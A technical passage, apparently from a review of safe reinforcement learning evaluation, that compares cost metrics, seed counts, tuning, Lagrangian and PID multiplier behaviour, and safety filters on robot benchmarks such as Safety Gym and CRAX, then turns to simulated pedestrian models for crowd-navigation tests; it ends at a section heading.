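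Real policies also differ in this way. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a software library of safe-learning methods, reports results for the Point robot on the easier constrained level of Goal. Two Lagrangian methods had similar average costs, 22.98 and 25.80, but the spread was 8.45 for one and 34.99 for the other. Cost can't be negative, so a spread larger than the average means many results were low and a few were very high.

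*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports CVaR over the worst half of test episodes. On the same Goal task, its CPO policies had an average cost of 42.6 and a worst-half average of 85.2, exactly twice as much, so the other half of the episodes must have had no cost. The average return was −0.36, which means the robots made essentially no progress, so the cost-free episodes aren't evidence of careful behavior. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because there were only ten test episodes for each of three training runs.

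Averages also leave out how long each violation lasts. Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of this for training, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. A tester computes it as follows:

1. In each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the robot completes between updates.
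3. Average the results over all the batches.

For example, if a robot's longest run of unsafe steps in a 50-step episode is 8, the episode's value is 0.16. If a second robot takes the same number of unsafe steps but never more than 3 in a row, the value is 0.06. Eckel and colleagues argue that the second robot is learning more usefully, because it finds the edge of the unsafe region by probing it. They report EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of the batches.

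EMCC can rank methods in the opposite order from cost rate. On a Safety-Gymnasium Circle task, a Lagrangian method based on SAC had a cost rate of 0.33, twice the 0.17 of one based on TRPO. But in the last third of training, the SAC method's EMCC was 0.21 and the TRPO method's was 0.58. Part of this gap may come from batch size, because EMCC uses the highest value in each batch. The TRPO method collected 20 episodes per batch and the SAC method only one, and the highest of 20 values tends to be larger than a single value. On Circle2D, a small custom task, CPO and a method called WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. This comparison is more reliable because CPO had the lower EMCC even though it used larger batches.

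A low EMCC doesn't mean that a policy is safe. In Circle2D, the reward draws the robot towards the centre of a forbidden circle. On one Circle2D level, the TRPO method learned to drive straight to the centre, which kept its unsafe stretches short. It had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, but its final cost was 9.39, above the limit of 5. EMCC is useful alongside the average cost, and a tester can also calculate it from the finished policy's test episodes.

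### Episodes that end early

Many simulated robots can fall over, which usually ends the episode. A robot that falls after 100 steps, 20 of them unsafe, has an episode cost of 20 and satisfies the limit of 25, although it was unsafe in a fifth of its steps. Its return is also low because the episode ended early. A tester who looked only at return and cost could mistake it for a cautious robot.

Eckel and colleagues saw part of this pattern with a one-legged hopping robot under a speed limit. Early in training, the TRPO method had lower episode costs than a SAC-based one, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO's EMCC, which accounts for episode length, was higher (0.85 against 0.76), though the different batch sizes may again explain some of the difference. Reporting the average episode length and the cost per step would reveal the problem without a new measure.

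Some methods end the episode when the accumulated cost reaches the limit. In the OmniSafe results, some of these methods have an average cost of exactly 25.00, and Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote that the stopping rule causes this. No episode can exceed 25 under this rule, so an average of exactly 25.00 means that essentially every episode reached the limit and the policy passed the test because the simulator stopped it.

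If a real robot has an emergency stop that works like this, it is fair to score the robot and the stop together, but the tester should report how often the stop triggered. To measure the policy alone, the tester has to switch off the stopping rule and let the episodes run to their normal end.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

The same method can produce very different policies from different seeds, so one training run is weak evidence about the method. To measure how much the number of seeds matters, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods, including unconstrained PPO, with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. For each number of seeds, they computed a 95 percent confidence interval around the mean final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of the mean. They then averaged these percentages over methods and over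 reward and cost.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Using more than five seeds brought only small gains on most tasks. However, the tasks differed widely, which the averages do not show. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 percent on Goal and Circle but still around 30 percent on Push, Lift and Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues report that the half-width on the hardest tasks remained about 30 percent even with 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

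Ray and colleagues used three seeds, as did Eckel and colleagues. If their tasks vary as much as those in CRAX, a typical result on a single task could be off by 40 percent in either direction, so a method that looks cautious could in fact be average. Averages over 18 environments are more reliable because they combine 54 runs per method.

A narrow interval from three seeds may also be due to luck. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A tester could not have detected this from the three-seed results alone, so it is better to fix the number of seeds in advance than to stop when the interval looks small enough.

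The mean return can be misleading when some runs fail completely. If four runs earn 80 and one earns 0, the mean is 64. The method then appears to give up 20% of its return for safety, even though four of the five policies gave up no return and the other failed to learn.

Something similar happened on another level of Circle2D, where WCSAC didn't find the best safe route with any of its three seeds, even though its average results looked as if it had. The designers estimated the best safe discounted return at between −11 and −12, and WCSAC averaged a return of −11.56 and a cost of 3.49, under the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues explain that it ignored the forbidden region in some runs and settled for a poor spot with no cost in others. A tester should plot every seed separately and check each one against the limit, because low-cost runs can bring the average under the limit even when other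 runs exceed it.

### Equal tuning effort

Every method has settings, such as the size of each update, and the choice of settings can determine how the methods rank. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and warned readers not to take the results as the best each class could do. Their ranking therefore partly reflects how well they tuned each class.

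Using the same settings for all methods doesn't guarantee fairness either. Under CRAX's shared defaults, FOCOPS earned a return of 50 on the easiest level of Push, well ahead of three PPO-based methods. All three overtook it once Tomilin and colleagues changed PPO's update size as described earlier. FOCOPS doesn't have that setting, but changing one of its own raised its return on the same task from 53 to 71, in somewhat longer runs. A tester who tuned only one side could therefore have made either side come out ahead.

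A fair procedure gives each method the same number of trial runs to tune both its general and safety-specific settings. It should pick the settings with the highest return among those that satisfy the cost limit, then retrain with fresh seeds for the final comparison. Without fresh seeds, the method with the most trials benefits most from luck. In the CRAX sweeps, settings affected return far more than cost, so unequal tuning mainly threatens claims about return, including claims that a method is too cautious.

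Scores also depend on the software used. Ji and colleagues compared ordinary algorithms in OmniSafe with versions in other libraries. On a running task with a two-legged simulated cheetah, TRPO scored about 3,300 in OmniSafe and 7,200 in Stable-Baselines3, although the results varied a lot in both. OmniSafe used one set of parameters for every task, while Stable-Baselines3 had separate parameters for each, so the gap may reflect tuning more than programming. Either way, a new method should run in the same software as the methods it is compared with, because copying their scores from an older publication mixes the effect of the method with that of the code.

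### Test episodes after training

A score can come from the last episodes of training or from separate episodes afterwards. During training, the robot deliberately varies its actions to learn, and its policy changes with each update. For a separate evaluation, the tester freezes the policy and can also remove the random variation, which may lower the cost if the robot was passing close to hazards.

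Safety Gym's reference values for return and cost come from the last five rounds of training, which is 150 episodes for the Point and Car robots. The CRAX paper is inconsistent about which episodes it uses. Its main text describes 128 evaluation episodes with the final policy, while an appendix describes totals from training. Either approach can work for comparing methods if every method is measured the same way. To decide whether to use a particular policy, the tester needs separate episodes with the policy frozen exactly as the robot will use it.

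The number of episodes determines how precisely the tester knows that policy's cost. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 35, the average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 11, so Policy B, whose cost is 35, could easily appear to satisfy a limit of 25. With 128 episodes, the standard error falls to about 3, which would usually be enough to show that the policy exceeds the limit. Collision rates in crowds are also hard to estimate from a few episodes, because collisions are rare. Extra episodes can't replace extra seeds, because they measure one policy more precisely but don't show what the method would produce if someone trained it again.

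## How conservative learned policies are on control benchmarks

In published comparisons, the methods that stay within the cost limit most reliably tend to earn much less return than the others. Low return alone is weak evidence that a method is too cautious, because in one benchmark, changing an ordinary training setting tripled the return of such a method without raising its cost.

### The published scores

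Ray and colleagues published the first large comparison in 2019, and it is now mostly of historical interest. They trained five methods on the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments with a cost limit of 25. The table gives their scores relative to unconstrained PPO, whose return and violation are 1 by definition. Like PPO, TRPO is a general algorithm that ignores cost.

| Method | Return | Violation | Return, Point only | Return, Car only | Return, Doggo only |
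| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |

CPO earned its high return by exceeding the cost limit, so its result doesn't show that the Lagrangian methods could have earned as much safely. The two Lagrangian methods on the Point robot are a better comparison because both kept roughly to the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian earned over 50 percent more than PPO-Lagrangian, but TRPO also earned more than PPO without cost constraints. Each Lagrangian method kept a similar share of its unconstrained version's return, about 39 percent for TRPO and 35 percent for PPO. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the underlying learning algorithm, not from how the two methods handle cost.

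PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.0 on Doggo, the four-legged robot, is harder to explain. Ordinary PPO learned to walk, and PPO-Lagrangian made progress with robots that don't need to walk. Perhaps a robot that can't yet walk stumbles into hazards, and the penalty discourages it from moving before it has learned how. Ray and colleagues did not test this, but a later experiment in CRAX gives it some support. Tomilin and colleagues trained policies with PPO alone, then switched to a safe-learning method for the second half of training. On the hardest level of Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step between hazards, using the safe-learning method from the start produced overly conservative policies that left much of the budget unused. Policies that had already learned to walk used more of it. Starting with PPO didn't help on Goal, where the robot doesn't need to walk, and on the arm task,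 Reach, it left every method except FOCOPS over the limit.

CRAX is the broadest recent comparison, with 24 combinations of task and level. The table shows how often each method met the limit of 25 and how often it had the highest return among the methods that did.

| Method | Within the limit | Highest safe return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
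| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 |
| PPO, unconstrained | 12% | 2 |

(CRPO works without a penalty. It improves reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces cost.)

These counts exaggerate some of the differences. P3O broke the limit on seven tasks, but never by more than 4. One of its eight wins came on the hardest level of Lift, where its return was 0.1 and every other safe method's was 0.0. The returns are more informative. PPO-Lagrangian earned less than half of the highest safe return on nine of the 23 tasks that remain when that level of Lift is excluded. P3O's extra return also came with larger violations of the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on the easiest levels, and P3O exceeded the limit by the most on every task where any of them exceeded it, except Circle.

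On Goal, Push and Circle, every method earned lower returns with images from a camera mounted on the robot than with the usual sensor readings, and lower still with images from a camera that watched from outside. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block in Push. Caution probably doesn't explain the lower returns, because the policies also had more trouble staying within the cost limit, and a cautious policy would have lowered its cost. Unconstrained PPO also lost return, so the robots most likely didn't learn to interpret the images well enough.

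### How much of the gap is caution

Tomilin and colleagues remark that PPO-Lagrangian fails to reach high rewards and call PPOPID "less conservative". But caution doesn't fully explain PPO-Lagrangian's low returns, because its cost is often not low where its return is. On the hardest level of Push, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS both used almost the entire cost budget (24.9 and 24.3), but FOCOPS earned about seven times the return (40.8 versus 5.8). The two harder levels of Reach show the same pattern.

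In runs by Tomilin and colleagues, lowering PPO's clip setting, which limits the size of each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O on the easiest level of Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The costs of all three methods stayed at about 25. Raising the small bonus for varying actions from 0.005 to 0.02 brought the three methods to between 70 and 75 on Push and tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return on Reach, from 38 to 117, again at about the same cost. In all these cases, the original policies had earned less return than was possible at that cost, and better training fixed much of the problem. On Goal, lowering the clip raised PPO-Lagrangian's return by only about 10 percent, so the original scores there probably represented the method more fairly.

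After the change, PPO-Lagrangian's 81 on Push was also well above the 64.5 that unconstrained PPO had scored with the original clip. Unconstrained PPO was an even worse baseline on the easier constrained level of Push with the Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium, where Ji and colleagues report that RCPO, a Lagrangian method, scored 5.30 times as much while staying within the limit. Testers who retune the safe methods should also retune the unconstrained one.

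On the easiest level of Height, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 and unconstrained PPO earned 5,230, though both were within the cost limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues found that no method they tracked there exceeded the limit, even during training. The gap is strange because PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero and rises only when the cost is too high. If it never rose, PPO-Lagrangian was in effect plain PPO, and the gap must have come from something else, such as luck in the training runs. But the multiplier may have risen, because CRAX adjusts it by comparing the average cost per step with the limit divided by the full length of an episode. A humanoid that falls over early can exceed this rate while its total cost is still below 25, and the penalty would then make it more careful than the limit requires. A record of the multiplier during training would show which explanation is right.

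Other policies do look cautious. When Tomilin and colleagues combined the Lagrangian approach with SAC instead of PPO, the resulting policies had costs of only 5.4 on Goal and 0.4 on a speed-limit task for the ant. PPO-Lagrangian used most of the cost budget on both tasks and earned more reward.

### What the unused budget was worth

An unused budget only matters if the robot could have bought return with it. Mixing a safe and a reckless policy, as in the invented task earlier, gives an estimate of its value. If the safe policy A has a cost below the limit d and the reckless policy B a cost above it, then choosing B for an episode with probability

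p = (d − J_c(A)) / (J_c(B) − J_c(A))

makes the average cost exactly d. The average return, J_r(A) + p · (J_r(B) − J_r(A)), is then a minimum for the constrained optimum.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on speed-limit tasks with a cost budget of 25. On the two-legged cheetah, FOCOPS had a return of 2,965 at a cost of only 2.4. The highest return of any safe policy was 3,027, at a cost of 19.8, so FOCOPS left nine-tenths of its budget unused but scored only 2 percent lower. (In Safety-Gymnasium's own results for this robot, the policy with the top return also had a cost near zero.) Unconstrained SAC had a return of 11,489 at a cost of 982. Running SAC in 2.3 percent of episodes and FOCOPS in the rest would use the whole budget and return about 3,162, so FOCOPS fell at least 6 percent short of the optimum.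 That loss is real but much smaller than the unused budget suggests, because a budget of 25 lets the cheetah break the speed limit in only 25 of 1,000 steps, which is too few to gain much.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the hardest level of Pathway in CRAX. PPO earned 11,025 at a cost of 36.7, and PPOCost earned 4,303 at 8.9. Choosing PPO in 58 percent of episodes and PPOCost in the rest gives a return of about 8,195 at the cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,076 at a cost of 14.8, so it missed at least about three quarters of the return available within the limit. Only part of this loss can be due to unused budget, because PPOCost earned twice as much as PPO-Lagrangian at a lower cost.

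Tomilin's game-based suite, HASARD, includes human scores averaged over ten episodes of each task, which Yu and colleagues compared with those of their own method, SDLA. On the hardest level of Detonator's Dilemma, where the cost limit was 5, people scored 37.1 at a cost of 4.1, and SDLA scored 20.8 at a cost of 3.9. Because the costs were similar, the difference in score is due to skill. On the easiest level of Volcanic Venture, where the limit was 50, people scored 57.1 at a cost of 46.0, and SDLA scored 44.5 at a cost of 29.5, so caution may explain part of the gap.

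SDLA's results also show that unused budget can be a misleading sign of timidity. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, SDLA earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, again with a limit of 50. PPOPID earned only 9.0 while using nearly the whole budget, and people earned 18.6 at a cost of 42.8.

### How the limit changes the loss

All of these comparisons use a single cost limit for each task, and the choice of limit can determine whether a method looks cautious. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (first titled *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). They trained PPO with 25 multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each held fixed throughout a run. Plotting the returns against the costs gives a curve that approximates the highest return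 available at each level of cost. A slightly stricter limit reduces return a lot where the curve is steep, but only a little where it is flat.

They also trained policies with the ordinary Lagrangian rule, which adjusts the multiplier during training, at limits of 10 and 25. The table shows averages over ten seeds on the easier constrained level with the Point robot.

| Task | Return, limit 10 | Cost | Return, limit 25 | Cost |
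| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.8 | 19.9 |
| Goal | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| Button | 0.5 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Push | 0.6 | 8.9 | 4.4 | 25.4 |

On Circle, the stricter limit did not reduce return. At a limit of 25, one of the policies with a fixed multiplier had a return of 45.2 and a cost of 4.8. The highest average return within that limit was only about 2 percent higher, at 46.1, with a cost of 23.4. But on Goal, the stricter limit reduced return by 70 percent, so a tester who knew only the results for a limit of 25 would think a policy with a return of 6.6 was hopeless.

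The policy trained for the stricter limit on Goal earned less return than it could have within that limit. A policy trained with one fixed multiplier had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 25.5. Running that policy in 39 percent of episodes and leaving the robot parked outside the hazards in the rest would give an average cost of 10 and an average return of about 9.3. That return is 2.7 higher than that of the policy trained for the stricter limit. The difference is nearly three times the standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. The policy trained for the stricter limit used nine-tenths of its budget but did worse because it got so little return for the cost it incurred.

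Spoor and colleagues conclude that no rule for adjusting the multiplier is consistently best, because the ranking changes with the limit even within one task. They recommend testing at several limits from both the steep and flat parts of the curve.

### Why a multiplier overshoots

Lagrangian methods have one well-understood way of becoming too cautious, at least for a while. After each round of training, the ordinary rule updates the multiplier λ as follows:

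λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. Stooke and colleagues trace the overshoot to this rule, which is what engineers call integral control because the response depends on the sum of all past errors. In one of their runs with the four-legged Doggo, the cost and the multiplier kept rising and falling throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

An invented example shows why. The limit d is 25, η is 0.01, and λ starts at 1, which holds the cost steady. The cost J_c has just jumped to 65 because the robot found a shortcut through the hazards. Each round of training changes the cost by 20 × (1 − λ), but the cost can't fall below zero. In the last two columns, λ has a second term, 0.02 × (J_c − d), which depends only on the current violation.

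| Update | Cost, ordinary rule | λ after update | Cost, with added term | λ after update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65 | 1.40 | 65 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.89 | 13 | 1.19 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.21 | 14 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.53 | 25 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 50 | 1.05 | 26 | 1.03 |

Under the ordinary rule, the cost is back at the limit by the fourth update. But λ has risen to 1.89 by then, so training keeps reducing the cost until it reaches zero. The cost stays at zero until λ falls below 1, and λ then keeps falling until the cost is above the limit again. A tester who stopped training at the seventh update would find a policy with zero cost and might call the method conservative, even though the same run has a cost of 50 eight updates later.

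The added term makes λ jump as soon as the violation occurs and drop as the cost comes down. The cost still falls below the limit, to about 9 at its lowest, but the next peak is under 28. This is the proportional part of the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, which sets

λ = max(0, K_P · violation + K_I · sum of violations + K_D · latest rise in cost).

The three K values are gains that the designer sets. In the version that Spoor and colleagues describe, the last term counts only increases in cost, so it can raise λ while the policy is still within the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may make training unstable.

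PID control seems to help more during training than with the finished policy. On every easiest-level CRAX task where either method exceeded the limit over the course of training, PPOPID exceeded it by less than PPO-Lagrangian. By the end of training, the gap between them was small. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after a lot of tuning.

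PID control also depends on well-chosen gains. On Goal with a cost limit of 10, the PID policies of Spoor and colleagues had an average cost of 27.5, which suggests that the gains were too small to control the cost. *LOCU* (2026) tested several sets of gains and also found that the multiplier's behaviour still depends on them.

### How much the multiplier's settings matter

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview, explains that a Lagrange multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. The OmniSafe library's documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, similarly warns that a large starting value or step size for the multiplier can lead to low reward. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) confirmed in experiments that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to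 the step size.

The CRAX results don't fit this account very well. When Tomilin and colleagues raised the step size of PPO-Lagrangian tenfold, its return on Goal hardly changed, from 34.5 to 34.1. On Reach, its return fell from 56.8 to 40.6, but its cost rose from 24.0 to 28.3, whereas excessive caution would have lowered the cost. The Reach result could be partly noise, since there were only three seeds per setting. Still, a tester should check that the cost also fell before attributing a low return to an aggressive multiplier.

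Several groups proposed new rules in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control, and reports up to 74 percent fewer violations, 89 percent smaller ones and 67 percent lower average costs. A more timid policy could also produce these reductions, so they need to be read together with the returns. Some researchers have replaced the single multiplier with a neural network that sets a separate one for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this amplifies the oscillations, because adjusting the network for one situation also changes its output for others.

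SDLA, the method of Yu and colleagues, calculates a new multiplier from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting the old one. The penalty begins when the batch's average cost, plus a second average cost that gives more weight to episodes with high returns, exceeds the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would begin once that cost exceeded half the limit.

Such an early penalty did not make the policy too cautious on the ant's speed-limit task, where it barely reduced the reward. SDLA had a reward of 3,200 and a cost of 19.7, while PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 3,206 and a cost of 22.5. SDLA's policy exceeded the limit at 6.7 percent of updates, compared with 38.7 percent for PPO-Lagrangian. SDLA changed its multiplier about eleven times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian did, so large changes in the multiplier aren't harmful in themselves if they come early enough.

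### A cost limit of zero

For some kinds of harm, a designer may want no unsafe steps at all. Setting d to zero turns the ordinary update into

λ ← λ + ηJ_c.

Cost can't be negative, so the penalty weight λ can never fall. Every accident in training, including those from random exploration, permanently increases it. The policy may therefore end up with a far larger penalty than it needs.

A small positive limit only partly solves the problem. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* uses a limit of 0.1. If one batch of episodes has an average cost of 10, λ rises by 9.9η. An accident-free batch lowers λ by 0.1η, so it takes 99 of them to undo that rise. The paper also uses a very small step size for the multiplier, 0.00001, which slows the build-up but also delays the penalty's effect.

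A policy can, however, keep its cost near zero without losing much return. Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL, which shows the policy its remaining cost budget, on the Goal task with the Car robot. During training, the unconstrained policy had an average return of 2.96 and an average cost of 19.9. Sauté RL had a return of 2.81, about 5 percent lower, and a cost of 0.22, and at least 99 percent of its episodes had no cost at all. A Lagrangian method that targets the worst episodes also reduced its average cost to about 1, but its return was lower, at 2.72, and its cost reached 39 or more in the worst 1 percent of episodes.

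These results came from a well-tuned version on one task. In CRAX, PPOSauté usually broke the limit, and its behaviour depended heavily on the discount factor it applied to later costs in the budget. On Goal, it earned a reward of 36.9 at a cost of 99.8 with a discount factor of 0.95, but a reward of −0.6 at a cost of 0.2 with a factor of 0.999. Testing only one of these settings would have made the method look either reckless or too cautious to do the task.

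### What a safety filter costs

Safety filters have a reputation for lowering return. In theory they don't have to. Suppose that the robot must never enter an unsafe state, and that the filter blocks an action only if no safe way of continuing would remain afterwards. Then:

1. Every policy that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged, so the best filtered policy earns at least as much as the best safe policy.
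2. Every policy becomes safe once it runs through the filter, so the best filtered policy can't earn more than the best safe policy.

The two are therefore equal. If training through the filter eventually finds the best policy, the filter costs no return in the long run.

This argument depends on demanding assumptions. The filter must block exactly the actions that make a violation unavoidable, so it can't include the safety margin that an imperfect model requires. It must also stay in place after training, because the policy never had to learn to avoid the blocked actions. And learning must find the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network after a finite amount of training. The argument also applies only when the designer allows no cost at all. If the designer allows an average cost of 25, a filter that prevents all cost is stricter than the designer intended and may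 reduce the robot's return.

Related methods have had mixed results. In GUARD, their suite with arms and drones, Zhao and colleagues included what they call hierarchical methods, which add a layer that corrects the policy's proposed actions. With robot arms, these methods did well on both reward and safety, while Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task. Since the arms could do the task safely, the safety requirement doesn't explain the Lagrangian methods' low returns. With more complex bodies, especially the ant, the hierarchical methods struggled to learn safe behaviour, and Lagrangian methods were the safest overall. Correcting individual actions seems to work when the layer can predict their consequences, which is much harder for a walking robot than for an arm on a fixed base.

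A tester with a simulator can estimate how often a filter rejects actions unnecessarily. Whenever the filter rejects an action, the tester saves the simulation's state, carries out the action in a copy and then lets a good backup controller take over. If the controller avoids all harm, the rejection was unnecessary. If it doesn't, a better controller might still have avoided harm, so the test gives a minimum for the number of unnecessary rejections.

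### Finding the cause of a low return

When a method meets the cost limit on a task but has a disappointing return, a tester can narrow down the cause in five steps, starting with the ones that rule out the most possibilities.

1. **Train without hazards.** If the return is still low, the robot hasn't learned the task, and there is no point in investigating its caution yet. If the robot does well, as unconstrained PPO did with Doggo, the trouble lies in the hazards or in how the method responds to their cost.

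2. **Train at several cost limits.** Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit lost much more return than loosening it gained. A well-trained method should behave like this. Because a designer can always mix two policies, the highest possible return rises more and more slowly as an average-cost limit is relaxed. If the cost follows the limit but the return hardly changes, the unused budget has little value, as on Circle. If neither of them changes, the limit isn't what restrains the policy.

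3. **Find the highest safe return that anyone has achieved.** This can come from another method, a mixture of two policies or a human player. The difference from the tested policy is a minimum for its shortfall. If the better policy has about the same cost, as with FOCOPS on the hardest level of Push, the tested policy is using its budget badly. If the better policy has a much higher cost, excessive caution becomes more plausible.

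4. **Retune the method.** The general settings should come first, because they affected return most in CRAX. If the return rises and the cost stays the same, the cause was poor training. If both rise towards the limit, the method was too cautious with its old settings. The method that supplied the comparison in the previous step deserves the same tuning effort, since its return may also be far from the optimum.

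5. **Watch the robot.** Plots of its path can separate causes that give identical scores. On the hardest level of Circle, Tomilin and colleagues show that unconstrained PPO orbits outside the permitted area for the entire episode, while a policy trained with CRPO follows a tighter loop inside it and briefly grazes one hazard. CRPO earned about half as much as PPO on that task, but its path leaves little unused room, so most of the loss probably comes from the boundary. A robot that circled far inside the boundary would be a better candidate for excessive caution. One that drove up to a box and then failed to push it would need more training, however low its cost.

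## Choosing the simulated people for a navigation test

Simulated pedestrians, unlike the gremlins in Safety Gym, have destinations and may or may not react to the robot. A tester has to decide how these people behave before judging whether a robot is too cautious around them, and that decision can reverse the conclusion. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) built the CrowdNav simulator and tested a rule-based robot in it. The robot reached its goal in 43 percent of runs when the people ignored it and in 99 percent when they reacted to it.

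### How simulated pedestrians move

Most simulators give each pedestrian a goal and a fixed rule that updates their velocity several times a second. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, or ORCA, is the usual choice. One step for one person works like this:

1. Start from the preferred velocity, which points straight at the person's goal at full speed.
2. For each neighbour, rule out every velocity that would lead to a collision within a set time.
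3. From the velocities that are left, take the one closest to the preferred velocity.

In symbols, the new velocity is the v that minimises

‖v − v_pref‖ over all v in V,

where V is the set of velocities that survive the second step and that the person can physically reach. The rule is reciprocal because each person counts on the other to do half of the avoiding.

The social force model treats people as particles that push each other away. A person's acceleration is

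(v_pref − v) / τ + (sum of the pushes from all neighbours) / m,

where v is the current velocity, m is the person's mass and τ sets how quickly they return to their preferred velocity. The main part of each push has the size

A · exp((r − d) / B),

where d is the distance between the two people's centres and r is the sum of their body radii. A is the strength of the push when they touch, and B sets how fast it fades: each extra B of distance cuts it to 37 percent. At each step, the simulator adds up the pushes, adjusts the velocity and moves the person a little way. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, add a sideways push so that people whose paths cross slip past each other. They also use a variant called the headed social force model, which gives each person a facing direction, so that people mostly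 turn and walk forwards instead of sliding sideways.

ORCA and social forces produce different crowds. If two people walk side by side at the same speed, they aren't on course to collide, so ORCA doesn't change their paths, while social forces push them apart. The main social force depends only on distance, so a person under social forces doesn't look ahead and may swerve late when someone approaches fast. ORCA people tend to walk in straight lines when nobody is near, which makes them easy to predict.

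A tester can also replay recorded trajectories, so that the simulated people follow the paths of real people. In *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind CrowdNav, ran experiments on recordings of dense crowds of various sizes. The speeds and hesitations in such data are real, but in a plain replay people can't react to the robot and may walk straight into it. It can be useful to remove one person from the recording, give the robot that person's starting point and destination, and compare its time with the time the person took. This comparison slightly favours a robot that takes the same path, because the others may have made room for the person it replaced.

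### Training with one model and testing with another

Van Der Meer and colleagues tested how much the choice of motion model for the simulated people matters. They trained three learning methods with each of three motion models (ORCA, social force and headed social force) in each of three settings (people crossing a circle, a stream of people moving parallel to the robot's route, and a mixture of the two), which produced 27 policies. They then tested every policy with all three motion models, in the circle and in the stream, with 5 to 25 people and 100 episodes per combination. The simulated people ignored the robot during training but reacted to it in the tests.

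An earlier survey had warned that results can change dramatically when the people in the test move differently from those in training. Van Der Meer and colleagues found a milder effect. SARL, the method that Chen and colleagues had introduced with CrowdNav, was the best of the three and reached its goal in nearly every episode, whichever rule moved the people. For SARL policies from the mixed setting, the motion model used in training made more difference than the one used in the test:

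- Training with ORCA people produced the least considerate robots, which came closest to people and accelerated hardest, especially in dense crowds.
- Training with social forces produced robots that kept the most space and moved most smoothly.
- Training with headed social forces produced the shortest paths and the fastest arrivals.

Robots trained with either force-based model kept more distance from people and accelerated less when tested with ORCA people than when tested with the model they had trained with. Robots trained with ORCA people accelerated harder when tested with the force-based models. ORCA people therefore seem to be the easiest to navigate around, so a good result with them alone is weak evidence that a robot navigates well.

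Results from three simple reference robots support this reading. One drove straight to its goal and ignored everybody, another took the shortest path but stopped whenever someone came within 20 centimetres, and the third followed ORCA. Their success rates fell as the crowd grew, and they did worst among social-force people and best among ORCA people. SARL's near-perfect success rate had hidden this difference in difficulty. The robot that ignores everybody is worth including in any test because it shows how often a robot would succeed with no skill, simply because the space is empty or people get out of its way.

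The comparison also shows how training conditions can make a robot more cautious. In one example with identical starting positions, a robot trained with social forces slowed down where paths crossed in the middle of the circle, while one trained with headed social forces went closer to people and arrived sooner. Van Der Meer and colleagues suggest that social forces make training so hard that the resulting policies become more cautious. That caution was partly useful, since it gave people more space.

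These differences between training models are less certain than they might seem from the number of episodes, because each of the 27 combinations had only one training run. The list above compares just three SARL policies, one per motion model, and the CRAX experiments with 20 seeds showed that two runs of the same method can differ a great deal.

### People who yield and people who ignore the robot

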